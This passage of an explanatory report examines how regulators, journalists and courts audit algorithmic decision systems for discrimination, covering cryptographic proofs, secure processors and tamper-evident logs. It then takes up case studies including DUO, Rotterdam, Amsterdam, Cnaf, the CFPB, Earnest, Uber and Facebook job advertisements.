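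| ZK-SR117 | The gap on a sample of past records | One type of credit model | 32 proofs of under 4 seconds each |

OATH proves the most useful statement for an authority, because only its audit covers the decisions that real applicants received.

### Secure processors

A hardware alternative is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a processor. The chip encrypts this area's memory so that even the machine's operating system can't read it. It also takes a fingerprint of the code and data the operator loads, and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this approach for public funding decisions.

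An audit of the lender would roughly follow the proposal in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The lender loads its model, and the authority loads its test program and test cases. The processor runs the test and signs the result together with the fingerprints of everything it used. The lender never sees the test cases, and the authority never sees the model. A public register lists the result so that applicants can later check that they are dealing with the model that passed.

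The main advantage of secure hardware is speed, since programs run almost as fast as usual. It can also run gradient-boosted trees without difficulty, because nobody has to translate the model into a special form. However, the authority has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whereas a zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions. Uddin and colleagues cite Foreshadow and Plundervolt, two attacks on Intel's SGX technology, as examples of how trust in the hardware can fail. They regard the choice between the two methods as a matter of policy, which seems right. Secure hardware is probably good enough for a routine check of a cooperative bank, but an authority that suspects a large company of fraud has more reason to worry about who controls the machines.

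Cloud companies already rent out machines with secure processors, and a lender's model with a few dozen inputs can run on one. Large language models are harder to run this way. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI doesn't offer this protection for requests to its Gemini models, and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the secure modes of specialised AI chips still need research before regulators can rely on them.

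A signed report covers only what happened inside the sealed area. The lender could run the approved model there and decide real applications on an ordinary server. To rule this out, every decision letter would need a signature that only the approved program can produce. The fingerprint also gives little assurance unless somebody has examined the code it identifies.

### What a valid proof leaves open

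Each of these methods proves only the statement chosen for it. The lopsided lender could prove that its approval gap is below 10 points even though it turned away good payers in group B twice as often as those in the other group. An authority that cares about good payers has to ask for a proof about them, which requires records of who repaid.

The data can also be false. Suppose the lender guesses applicants' groups from their names and records 50 refused applicants from group B as members of group A. Group B's approval rate becomes 450 out of 950, or 47.4%, and group A's becomes 500 out of 1,050, or 47.6%. The 5-point gap almost disappears, though no decision has changed. Cryptography can prevent the lender from altering a label after committing to it, but it can't establish that the label was right.

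The proof doesn't cover decisions made outside the system. If human reviewers account for 40 of group A's 500 approvals, the lender can prove a gap of 1 point for its model while applicants experience a gap of 5. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argued more broadly that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in social processes and not in the code. Even so, an authority that wants to trace bias to the reviewers still has to establish what the model did.

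### What an agency could require now

Hiding the model from the checker is most useful when the checker has no right to see it, as with a consumer group or a rival's auditor. An authority with inspection powers and a duty of confidentiality usually needs this less. Its bigger problem is that the lender could show it the wrong model or edited records. Ordinary hashing and signatures deal with much of this and take almost no computation.

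The authority could require the lender to deposit a fingerprint whenever it changes its system. The fingerprint should cover the weights, the code that prepares the data, the approval threshold and the settings of the explanation tool, because moving the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 changes who gets a loan even if the weights stay the same. If each new fingerprint also incorporates the previous one, the lender can't insert or remove a version later. Uddin and colleagues include a similar chain of versions in their design and note that it requires nothing beyond the hashing. When inspectors get the files, they recompute the fingerprints and check whether they match the deposited ones.

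The lender would also need to log the inputs, score, model version, decision and any human override for each application, sign the entry, and give the applicant a copy. Once a day it would send the authority a fingerprint of the log. It could still write a false entry on the day, but it couldn't rewrite last year's entries after hearing of an investigation. Inspectors can catch false entries by asking randomly selected applicants for their copies.

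With a deposited model and a reliable log, the authority can re-run past cases. It picks them at random after the lender has handed in the log, runs the recorded inputs through the deposited model, and compares the results with the decisions applicants received. If the lender used a different model that changed 5% of decisions, checking 59 cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If the other model changed only 1% of decisions, the authority needs to check about 300 cases for the same chance.

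Re-running works only if the lender has kept the old software, any random seeds and the exact inputs, since a credit bureau's record may have changed by the following week. Even then, rounding on a different computer may change a score from 0.6000 to 0.5999 and turn an approval into a refusal, so inspectors should compare scores as well as decisions before they accuse anyone. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues mention that an auditor with the training data, the random seed and the final weights can repeat the model's training. This takes more computing than re-running decisions, but it would show whether the lender built the model from the records it handed over.

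## Audits of systems used by public bodies

The best-documented audits of government systems used no cryptography. Auditors, journalists and rights bodies worked from published rules, model files, tables of past decisions and interviews with staff. Five cases from the Netherlands, Sweden and France allow a comparison of these kinds of evidence. All five systems choose whom to investigate for fraud or overpayment, so the favourable decision is not to investigate.

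### DUO: simple rules with an unequal effect

DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays students who live away from their parents about €200 a month more than those who live at home. To catch students who only claimed to have moved out, it used a risk profile based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. The profile rated vocational students as a higher risk, as DutchNews.nl (2024) reports. It also gave a higher risk rating to students who lived with a brother or an aunt, although the law entitles them to the larger grant. DUO's investigators then decided whom to check.

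The profile was simple enough to apply with pencil and paper, and it did not refer to ethnic origin. Journalists gave the first warning. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, the student had a migration background in 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants, and students won one case in four. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, withdrew the risk profile, told DUO to check a random sample instead, and commissioned an investigation from the consultancy PwC. In March 2024 PwC concluded that the system had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities. Parliament received a second analysis at the same time, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests such systems.

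The 98% figure was alarming but hard to interpret, because a case reaches court only after DUO has scored, selected and visited a student and reclaimed the money, and the student has appealed. Groups could have been treated differently at any of these steps. DUO also had no data on students' migration background, so the early investigations relied on surnames and estimates, as Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains.

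In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied aggregated figures on the migration background of more than 300,000 students from 2014 to 2022. Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination* concludes from them that the checking process as a whole was biased against students with a non-European migration background. Even among students with a low risk rating, those with that background received more visits. The risk rating can't explain that difference, which points to the investigators' own choices.

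The government apologised in spring 2024, and Dijkgraaf called it "worrying" that nobody had evaluated the process for so long. According to Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*, a Dutch court ruled on 29 October 2024 that evidence is invalid if it comes from a checking process that indirectly discriminates. An agency that never tests how it selects people for checks may therefore lose its cases against them, even against students who did cheat.

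### Linking decisions to national statistics

Many agencies have the same problem as DUO: they don't know which of the people they deal with belong to a protected group, and often they have no legal reason to ask. A statistics office can solve it without telling the agency anybody's origin. In outline, the procedure has three steps:

1. The agency sends the office a list of people, with each person's risk category and whether the agency checked them.
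2. The office matches the list to its population records, which include where people and their parents were born.
3. It counts the people in each combination of background, risk category and outcome, and returns only the totals, leaving out very small groups.

With totals for each step of the process, an auditor can work out where a disparity arises. The following figures are invented:

| | Non-European background | Other students |
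|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Rated high-risk | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| High-risk students visited | 400 (10%) | 400 (10%) |
| Rated low-risk | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| Low-risk students visited | 120 (2%) | 360 (1%) |
| All students visited | 520 (5.2%) | 760 (1.9%) |

The visit rates differ by 3.3 percentage points. If investigators had visited 1% of low-risk students in both groups, the rate for students with a non-European background would have been 4.6%. The risk profile therefore accounts for 2.7 points of the difference and the investigators for 0.6. An auditor who asked only for the bottom row would find the disparity but not know whether to change the rules or retrain the investigators.

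The method has limits. Country of birth is only a rough guide to ethnic origin, and it misses people whose families have lived in the country for several generations. The auditor also has to go back to the statistics office with every new question. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), private companies can't request such statistics, so the hypothetical lender could not check its approvals this way.

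The same paper tested an alternative that needs no data on origin. Its software groups students with similar characteristics into clusters and looks for the cluster that the risk profile treats worst. The students in that cluster were more often in vocational education, lived close to their parents, and were more often aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. These characteristics matched the national statistics on migration background. But the risk profile used education, distance from parents and age as inputs, so it isn't surprising that the software picked out students who scored badly on them. The result gave the auditors a good idea of where to look, but they still needed the statistics to connect those students with a migration background.

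### Rotterdam: the model file and the training data

Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model in 2017 to rank people on welfare by the risk that they were receiving money unlawfully. It scored each person between 0 and 1, and the city invited those with the highest scores to an interview, unless it had investigated them recently. The model had 315 inputs, including personal details such as mental health history, relationships and languages spoken.

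In 2021 the city paused the model after external, government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could lead to biased results. This account comes from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which carries an article from the later press investigation.

The journalists, from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, wanted to test a model directly, so they sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Only Rotterdam supplied the file containing the fitted model, after a year of negotiations. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that they obtained the training data because officials sent some histograms without realising that the source code contained the underlying records.

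With the model file, the journalists could calculate a score for anyone, real or invented, and see what changed it. Being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch raised the score. Tables of past decisions could have shown that the city investigated women more often, but not whether the model used sex itself or only other inputs correlated with it, such as having children. The training data gave the journalists realistic combinations of characteristics to test, but these records came from earlier investigations, so they don't represent everyone on welfare in the city.

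The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It had the data to do so for at least sex, age and language, which were among the model's inputs, so its staff could have quickly compared average scores between groups.

Rotterdam has not used the model since the beginning of 2022. According to *Reexamining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city looked into an improved version, but this did not produce a usable algorithm.

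### Amsterdam: an interpretable model that failed in use

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with its Smart Check model, which scored new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need further investigation. An employee then looked at the flagged applications. The city chose an explainable model with 15 inputs over more opaque alternatives, much as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. It consulted academics, outside advisers and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city revised the model. The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes an analysis of bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other sensitive characteristics.

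The city then piloted the model on live applications, and it was again biased. A project summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund mentions bias against women in particular. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model was also no more effective than the caseworkers, and the city dropped it.

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published their analysis in 2025. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city disclosed several versions of the model and data on how it evaluated real applicants in response to a public records request. Outsiders rarely get both, and testing a single version on old data would have given the journalists a fairly reassuring picture of a model the city had already corrected.

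A model can pass its tests and then fail in use. Its training data come from past investigations, and caseworkers chose whom to investigate, so the people in those records differ from later applicants. Correcting one disparity can also leave another in place. For example, a model might wrongly flag 15% of honest Dutch applicants and 15% of honest foreign applicants, so a test by nationality would show no disparity. Within each group, it could still wrongly flag 20% of honest women and 10% of honest men.

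Critics can reasonably cite Smart Check as evidence that good intentions and a readable model don't guarantee fair results. But the safeguards also worked, since the city tested the model on live cases before relying on it, found the problem, and stopped. DUO and Rotterdam used their systems for years without any comparable test.

### Sweden: outcome data without the model

The Swedish social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a risk-profiling algorithm to choose which parents to investigate over temporary parental benefit, which is paid mainly to those who stay at home with a sick child. In 2018 the social insurance inspectorate, ISF, concluded that the algorithm, as then designed, did not meet the standard of equal treatment. According to Amnesty International, the agency replied that ISF's analysis was flawed and rested on dubious grounds. In 2020 the agency's former data protection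 officer warned that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the agency refused to give journalists the code, the input variables or its more recent fairness evaluations, and even withheld figures it had already published in its annual reports. The journalists instead got outcome data from the inspectorate. Their analysis found that the system disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

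They could therefore show that outcomes were unequal, but not which inputs caused the inequality. The agency feared that disclosure would help people evade investigation, but declined to explain how a table of results by sex or country of birth could do that.

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection of the agency in June 2025 and closed the case that November with its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. Computer Weekly reports that the agency had by then suspended the risk profile, and that IMY noted the agency had no current plan to resume using it. This is a good result for future applicants, but parents whom the agency had already investigated still don't know whether the profiling was lawful.

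### France: published code and disputed statistics

Cnaf, the French family benefits fund, pays 13.8 million households through 101 local offices. Since 2011 it has used a statistical model to choose which files to check. The current version, introduced in January 2026, selects households that Cnaf has probably overpaid by at least €600 over six months. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the fund chose logistic regression because people can read the effect of each variable. The fund left out nationality, gender and address, and published the code for the first time.

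Readers can see an odds ratio for every characteristic in the model. The odds are the chance of a large overpayment divided by the chance of no large overpayment. In the part of the model that applies to recent months, receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits multiplies the odds by 2.9. Receiving more than €250 a month of the in-work benefit multiplies them by 2.6, and moving on or off the minimum income benefit at least twice in two years multiplies them by 1.8. Together, the three characteristics multiply the odds by 2.9 × 2.6 × 1.8, or about 13.6. If a household with none of them had a 2% chance of a large overpayment, an otherwise identical household with all three would have a chance of about 22%. Earning twice the minimum wage multiplies a household's odds by 0.4.

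Fifteen organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the system in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They regard the use of several of these variables as direct discrimination on the basis of economic vulnerability or family situation, both protected grounds under French law. The list of odds ratios comes from La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026).

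The code can't show how many people in each group Cnaf ends up checking. For that, the claimants relied on a study by the fund's own statisticians from October 2025. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* quotes these figures for the previous model, which dated from 2018:

| Households | Share of all recipients | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of checks triggered by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
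| Single women with children | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| On the minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Receiving the allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Two French adults | 29% | 16% | 17% |

Based on the first row, single mothers were about five times as likely as other households to face a check triggered by the score. The claimants say that the same groups are over-represented under the new model, although it uses neither sex nor nationality. One possible proxy, easily seen in the code, is whether a household could receive or pay child maintenance, which mostly applies to separated parents. The part of the new model for earlier months multiplies the odds by 1.9 for these households.

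Cnaf says its study is not reliable or significant enough to prove discrimination. It argues that the model is designed to find where overpayments occur, that it needs the variables anyway to calculate benefits, and that random selection would put pressure on other groups. The claimants answer that poor households make more mistakes because the rules for their benefits are complicated, and that the state can't use its own complexity as a justification.

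The study doesn't show whether single mothers were also five times as likely to have been overpaid, which would explain the extra checks. Cnaf is unusually well placed to find out because it built the model from surveys of a representative sample of files. It could use them to calculate how often each group is overpaid and how often the model wrongly flags its members. In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the public body that defends citizens' rights, told the court that Cnaf had not provided enough information to show that the extra checks were necessary and appropriate.

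#### What happens after the score

The fund says that the model plays a small part, selecting less than 1% of checks, and that a person always decides whether to start one. That percentage counts tens of millions of automatic comparisons with other agencies' data as checks. The model selected 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out on documents or in person. The Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) reports that it selected almost 52% of the 91,000 home visits in 2024. During these visits, the most intrusive kind of check, inspectors can look through documents and question neighbours. The claimants cite an account of an inspector who counted toothbrushes.

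According to Cnaf's own figures for the older model, local offices checked 28% of households with a score between 0.6 and 0.7 within a year, and 63% of those above 0.9. The fund cites the 37% left unchecked as proof that the decision isn't automatic. The claimants argue that the score still largely determines who is checked, which would matter under the EU court's SCHUFA ruling. Minutes of the fund's ethics committee support their argument, recording that offices check nearly all the files in the top 1%.

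Staff of the Défenseur des droits visited three local offices and found practices that they could not have found in the code or the statistics. For document checks, managers have to work through the software's whole list. For home visits, they choose from the highest-scoring files by their own criteria and don't report these choices to Cnaf. Cnaf said that inspectors never learn why the model selected a file, to keep them neutral, but complaints to the Défenseur des droits included inspectors' reports that stated the reason.

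Discrimination could enter in two places, and the published code covers only one of them. To examine the other, an auditor would need a record of which files each manager passed over, but the local offices don't report this.

Ten more organisations joined the case in November 2025, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). As of January 2026, the claimants expected a hearing that spring. Members of the fund's ethics committee have already discussed the alternative of random checks, and a debate about them will be hard to avoid, according to Cnaf's minutes from November 2025.

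### Courts of audit

National audit offices have a standing right to examine public bodies, so they can act without waiting for a complaint or a chance disclosure. The best-known early example is the Netherlands Court of Audit's May 2022 review of nine government algorithms. Its auditors checked each one against a fixed list of requirements on governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

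A review of this kind examines an agency's controls, for example whether it tests for bias and knows who may change the model. It would have caught DUO's failure to evaluate its checks. It doesn't measure outcomes, though, and Smart Check might well have passed.

Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, has since examined discrimination more directly in *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), which addresses recommendations to Försäkringskassan, the police, the employment service and other agencies. It found that the seven agencies it audited were well prepared to handle complaints, but that their preventive work consisted mostly of general measures, such as training on the values of public administration. They had usually not analysed where ethnic discrimination might occur. This lack of analysis is a serious weakness when selection is automated, because parents who don't know they were selected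 using a risk profile have no reason to complain.

Audit offices also have priorities besides fairness. The French Cour des comptes called in 2023 for more data mining to detect benefit fraud, and in 2025 it suggested that the pension branch could find more fraudulent payments with AI. An office that presses agencies to find more fraud can still audit how they do it, but it should treat the two as separate tasks.

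### Which evidence found what

| System | From the rules or the model | From data on outcomes | From process records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | Possible proxies, such as vocational education | More checks on students of non-European background, even at low risk | No evaluation for years |
| Rotterdam | Sex, parenthood and poor Dutch affected the score | Little, because the available records covered only people already investigated | People could not tell that the model had flagged them |
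| Smart Check | Few inputs, all readable | Bias in the live pilot, and no gain over caseworkers | Objections from welfare recipients |
| Försäkringskassan | Nothing, because the agency withheld it | Unequal selection | Internal doubts about the legal basis |
| Cnaf | Which benefits and family circumstances raise the score | The share of checks that fall on each group | Unreported choices by local managers |

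Reading the rules was the quickest way to form a suspicion, but it never showed the size of a disparity, and the DUO and Cnaf rules looked neutral on sex and origin. Outcome data established the disparity in four of the five cases, in Sweden without the agency's help. But auditors could learn little about the cause from these data unless they also had the model or figures for each step. Only process records showed what staff did with a score.

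The bodies also differed in which data they lacked. DUO didn't know students' backgrounds, so it needed help from Statistics Netherlands. Rotterdam and Cnaf already held data on sex and family situation and could have checked for disparities in either at any time. Cnaf also knows recipients' nationality, but it can't use this to detect discrimination against French citizens of foreign origin.

These audits provide much less evidence about whether the examined version was the one in use. Rotterdam developed a new model every year, so a single model file covers only some of the people the city investigated. In France, the claimants first had to argue from the variables of a 2014 version because Cnaf would not release the 2018 version. Cnaf published its new model on 15 January 2026, five days before it filed a brief that still defended keeping the code secret. By April the variables of the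 2018 model were also public, but Cnaf had already replaced that model.

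## Examinations of private companies' systems

Private companies rarely have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so journalists usually can't get a company's model the way they got the one in Rotterdam. Some authorities have used their own powers to examine companies' systems. Others have acted on tests by outsiders who used a system as ordinary customers, and New York City makes employers hire an auditor.

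### US examiners who built fairer models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, inspects large lenders. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card and car-loan companies that use scoring models.

Examiners analysed approvals and prices at the credit card companies and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Some of the scoring models contributed to this disparity. The examiners then used open-source software to look for better models that kept each company's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparity meaningfully and predict about as well.

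One common way to find such a model is to penalise the gap between groups. Fitting software normally looks for the weights with the smallest prediction error. It can instead look for the smallest value of

prediction error + λ × gap

where λ sets how much the gap counts. For the hypothetical lender with a 5-point gap, the search might produce these invented results:

| λ | Prediction error | Gap in approvals |
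|---|---|---|
| 0 (the lender's model) | 0.100 | 5.0 points |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.2 points |

With λ at 0.1, the gap shrinks by 2 points and the error rises by only 1%, so the lender would struggle to explain why it needs its original model. With λ at 2, the gap almost disappears, but the error rises by 15%, which could mean many more defaults. Examiners should compare the models on applicants whose records the software didn't use, because a search through many models will find some that look fairer by chance.

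A search like this shows whether the lender could have avoided a gap in approval rates, which the rates alone don't show. But the bureau named no companies and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large a reduction it considered meaningful or how much loss of accuracy it would have accepted.

The examiners told the companies to search for alternative models, write down the business need that each model serves, and record why they adopted or rejected each alternative. They didn't force their own models on the companies, which seems sensible because a lender may know of a practical problem with the examiners' version. The written records also give the next inspection team something to check.

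Some of the car-loan companies' models had more than a thousand inputs. The companies kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, even if it might also predict a protected characteristic. They had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before using them.

The examiners also looked at how the car-loan companies chose the reasons in their refusal letters. US rules require these reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. The companies had never checked that their method produced accurate reasons, so the examiners ordered them to test it. In January 2025, CFPB staff were still reviewing the results and had not established how many of the reasons were wrong.

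### Federal policy since 2025

Much of this work relied on the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. NCLC, a US consumer law centre, traces the test in the credit regulations to 1977. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to stop using the test.

A year later, on 22 April 2026, the bureau issued a rule that removed the test. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule, which took effect on 21 July, also states that the federal credit discrimination law doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. The bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

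A scoring model will rarely provide evidence of intentional discrimination, because it can disadvantage Black applicants through proxies without anyone intending it. Under the new policy, the bureau also has little reason to look for a less discriminatory model.

Companies must still give refused applicants specific reasons, so federal examiners still have a legal basis for checking whether explanations match the model. They have largely lost the legal basis for checking whether outcomes are fair.

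Two non-profits and two companies that test lending models, BLDS and SolasAI, sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the rule, as Consumer Finance Monitor reports. They argue that the bureau exceeded its authority. The two companies have a commercial interest, because lenders have less reason to buy their tests if disparate impact is lawful.

### Earnest: a drop-down menu without the real reasons

States can investigate lenders under their own laws. Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, on 10 July 2025, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The settlement agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the evidence in unusual detail.

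Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. Staff had chosen the model's inputs and weights by hand. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before the company assessed whether they could repay.

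Investigators also read policies and internal chats, where they found problems that an auditor who could only query the model would have missed. Earnest's written policy required senior approval for any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could overrule the model on their own. One document had five pages of factors for underwriters to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. In the chats, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Another policy required staff to certify that each new lending criterion was fair, but the compliance officer never received any certificates.

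The clearest evidence concerned explanations. Employees who refused an application manually had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational inputs such as the college default rate, even though the model used them. If the true reason was missing, the employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce one. An employee then had to infer the scoring model's reason for refusing the applicant without being able to see it.

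Investigators could compare Earnest's menu with the list of model inputs and see that some letters could not have been accurate. They didn't need a theory of faithfulness or a test of SHAP to do this. Earnest's menu shows that serious errors can arise when lenders translate a tool's output into standard phrases, a step that FinRegLab's study could not test.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for fairness every year and must not use college default rates or school rankings. It must also use interpretable models and be able to validate every reason it gives in a refusal letter. The requirement most useful for a future inspection is to keep an inventory of its models with their parameters, training data and dates of use. Earnest must also keep the inputs, the model's prediction and the decision for each application.

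The state could use these records to re-run past cases through the model in use at the time. The settlement doesn't require Earnest to deposit fingerprints of its models, which would make the records stronger evidence, since the company could otherwise edit the inventory before handing it over. The settlement also gives no approval rates, so the public can't judge how large the alleged disparities were.

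### Recruitment tools in the United Kingdom

From August 2023 to May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection authority, audited consenting companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Its November 2024 report covers tools that find candidates, screen applications and help select people for interviews.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed a person's sex or ethnic origin from the application, or just from the name. The companies often used these guesses to monitor bias, but the ICO found that they weren't accurate enough for that purpose. A few wrong labels can hide a real gap between groups, as in the earlier example of a lender that guesses applicants' groups from their names. Some suppliers had also collected far more data than they needed, and a few had built large databases of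 people without their knowledge.

The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part. However, the companies had volunteered, and those with the most to hide could decline. The published report doesn't name the suppliers or compare selection rates between groups, so it is good evidence about how suppliers handle data but tells us much less about whether their tools are fair.

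In June 2025 the ICO made automated decisions in recruitment a priority of its AI and biometrics strategy and planned to work with large employers as well as platforms. Including employers matters because they decide how to use a tool's ranking and whom to interview.

### Uber: was a human involved?

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. Uber had suspended drivers' accounts when its software flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. The authority found that software had made these decisions with no human involvement, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The events took place between 2018 and 2022, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has since stopped the violations.

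The case began with French drivers, but the Dutch authority led it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority helped carry out the checks and analyse the evidence. Neither the board's summary nor the French authority's announcement specifies which logs, code or internal messages the inspectors examined.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone, so inspectors had to establish how a suspicion or a low rating led to a suspension and whether a person intervened. They did not have to test the software for accuracy or bias, and neither account mentions a finding on whether the fraud detection was accurate or treated groups of drivers differently. The fine is therefore not evidence that Uber's system discriminated.

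Uber and the Dutch regulator that fined it disagree even on basic facts. Sterling reports for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software flagged possible fraud when, for example, a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently removed a driver without human review, but the authority found that software had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber has appealed.

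A complete log could largely settle whether a person reviewed a case. If the log shows that an account closed two seconds after a driver's rating fell below a limit, nobody reviewed the case. If it shows that an employee spent ten minutes on the file, the employee probably reviewed it. Cases are harder to judge when an employee clicks "confirm" on hundreds of files a day. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority argued in a 2025 consultation draft that human reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. An inspector could check how often reviewers overrule the software.

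Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority hasn't published a total. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4%.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

Outsiders can sometimes test a company's system without its permission. Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, did this in 2021 by buying Facebook advertisements for real job vacancies in the United Kingdom. It asked Facebook to show them to adults in the country and to aim for clicks, but did not ask for men or women. Facebook's own reports to advertisers then showed who had seen each one:

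| Job advertised | Audience |
|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Airline pilot | 75% men |
| Psychologist | 77% women |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |

Chance can't explain such a pattern. Even if only 100 people had seen the mechanic advertisement, a system that ignored sex would almost never have shown it to 96 men. Since the advertiser had not chosen an audience by sex, the skew must have arisen in Facebook's delivery of the advertisements. Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands and France. In June 2023, it and local women's rights groups took the results to the two countries' equality bodies.

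Two public bodies have found discrimination in how Meta, Facebook's owner, shows job advertisements, and neither needed the algorithm or its source code to do so. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex. France's Défenseur des droits, which also handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, finding indirect discrimination, and gave Meta three months to report what it would do about it.

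This was possible because, under discrimination law, once a complainant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to show that there was none or that it had a good justification. Meta pointed out that it restricts how employers can target job advertisements, but those restrictions limit what the employer can choose, and here the employer had not chosen an audience by sex.

Indirect discrimination doesn't require an algorithm to use sex as an input. Men may click on mechanic jobs more often, so an algorithm optimized for clicks would show them the advertisement even if it had no information about anyone's sex. The test can't rule out this explanation, and it can't separate the effect of predicted clicks from that of other advertisers' bids for the same audience. Whatever the cause, the woman who wants to be a mechanic never sees the vacancy.

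The equality bodies' findings aren't binding court judgments. Outsiders can repeat the experiment fairly cheaply with new advertisements, but they can't easily check whether Meta has repaired the algorithm or only changed what happens to advertisements that look like tests.

This method also works only if the system reports its results to outsiders. Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an advertisement, but a bank doesn't tell applicants how many women it approved. An outsider would have to submit many applications to find out.

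### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Researchers, rather than a public authority, carried out the best-known examination of a private company's algorithm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers had the scores, medical records and costs of almost 50,000 patients at one large hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra care.

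The software predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test of its accuracy by group would have found little wrong. But the researchers also compared the scores with patients' health. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally sick white patients because they received less care. The software therefore treated them as healthier than they were, although it didn't use race as an input.

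The researchers then simulated a programme that selected people by need. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised Black patients' share of places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

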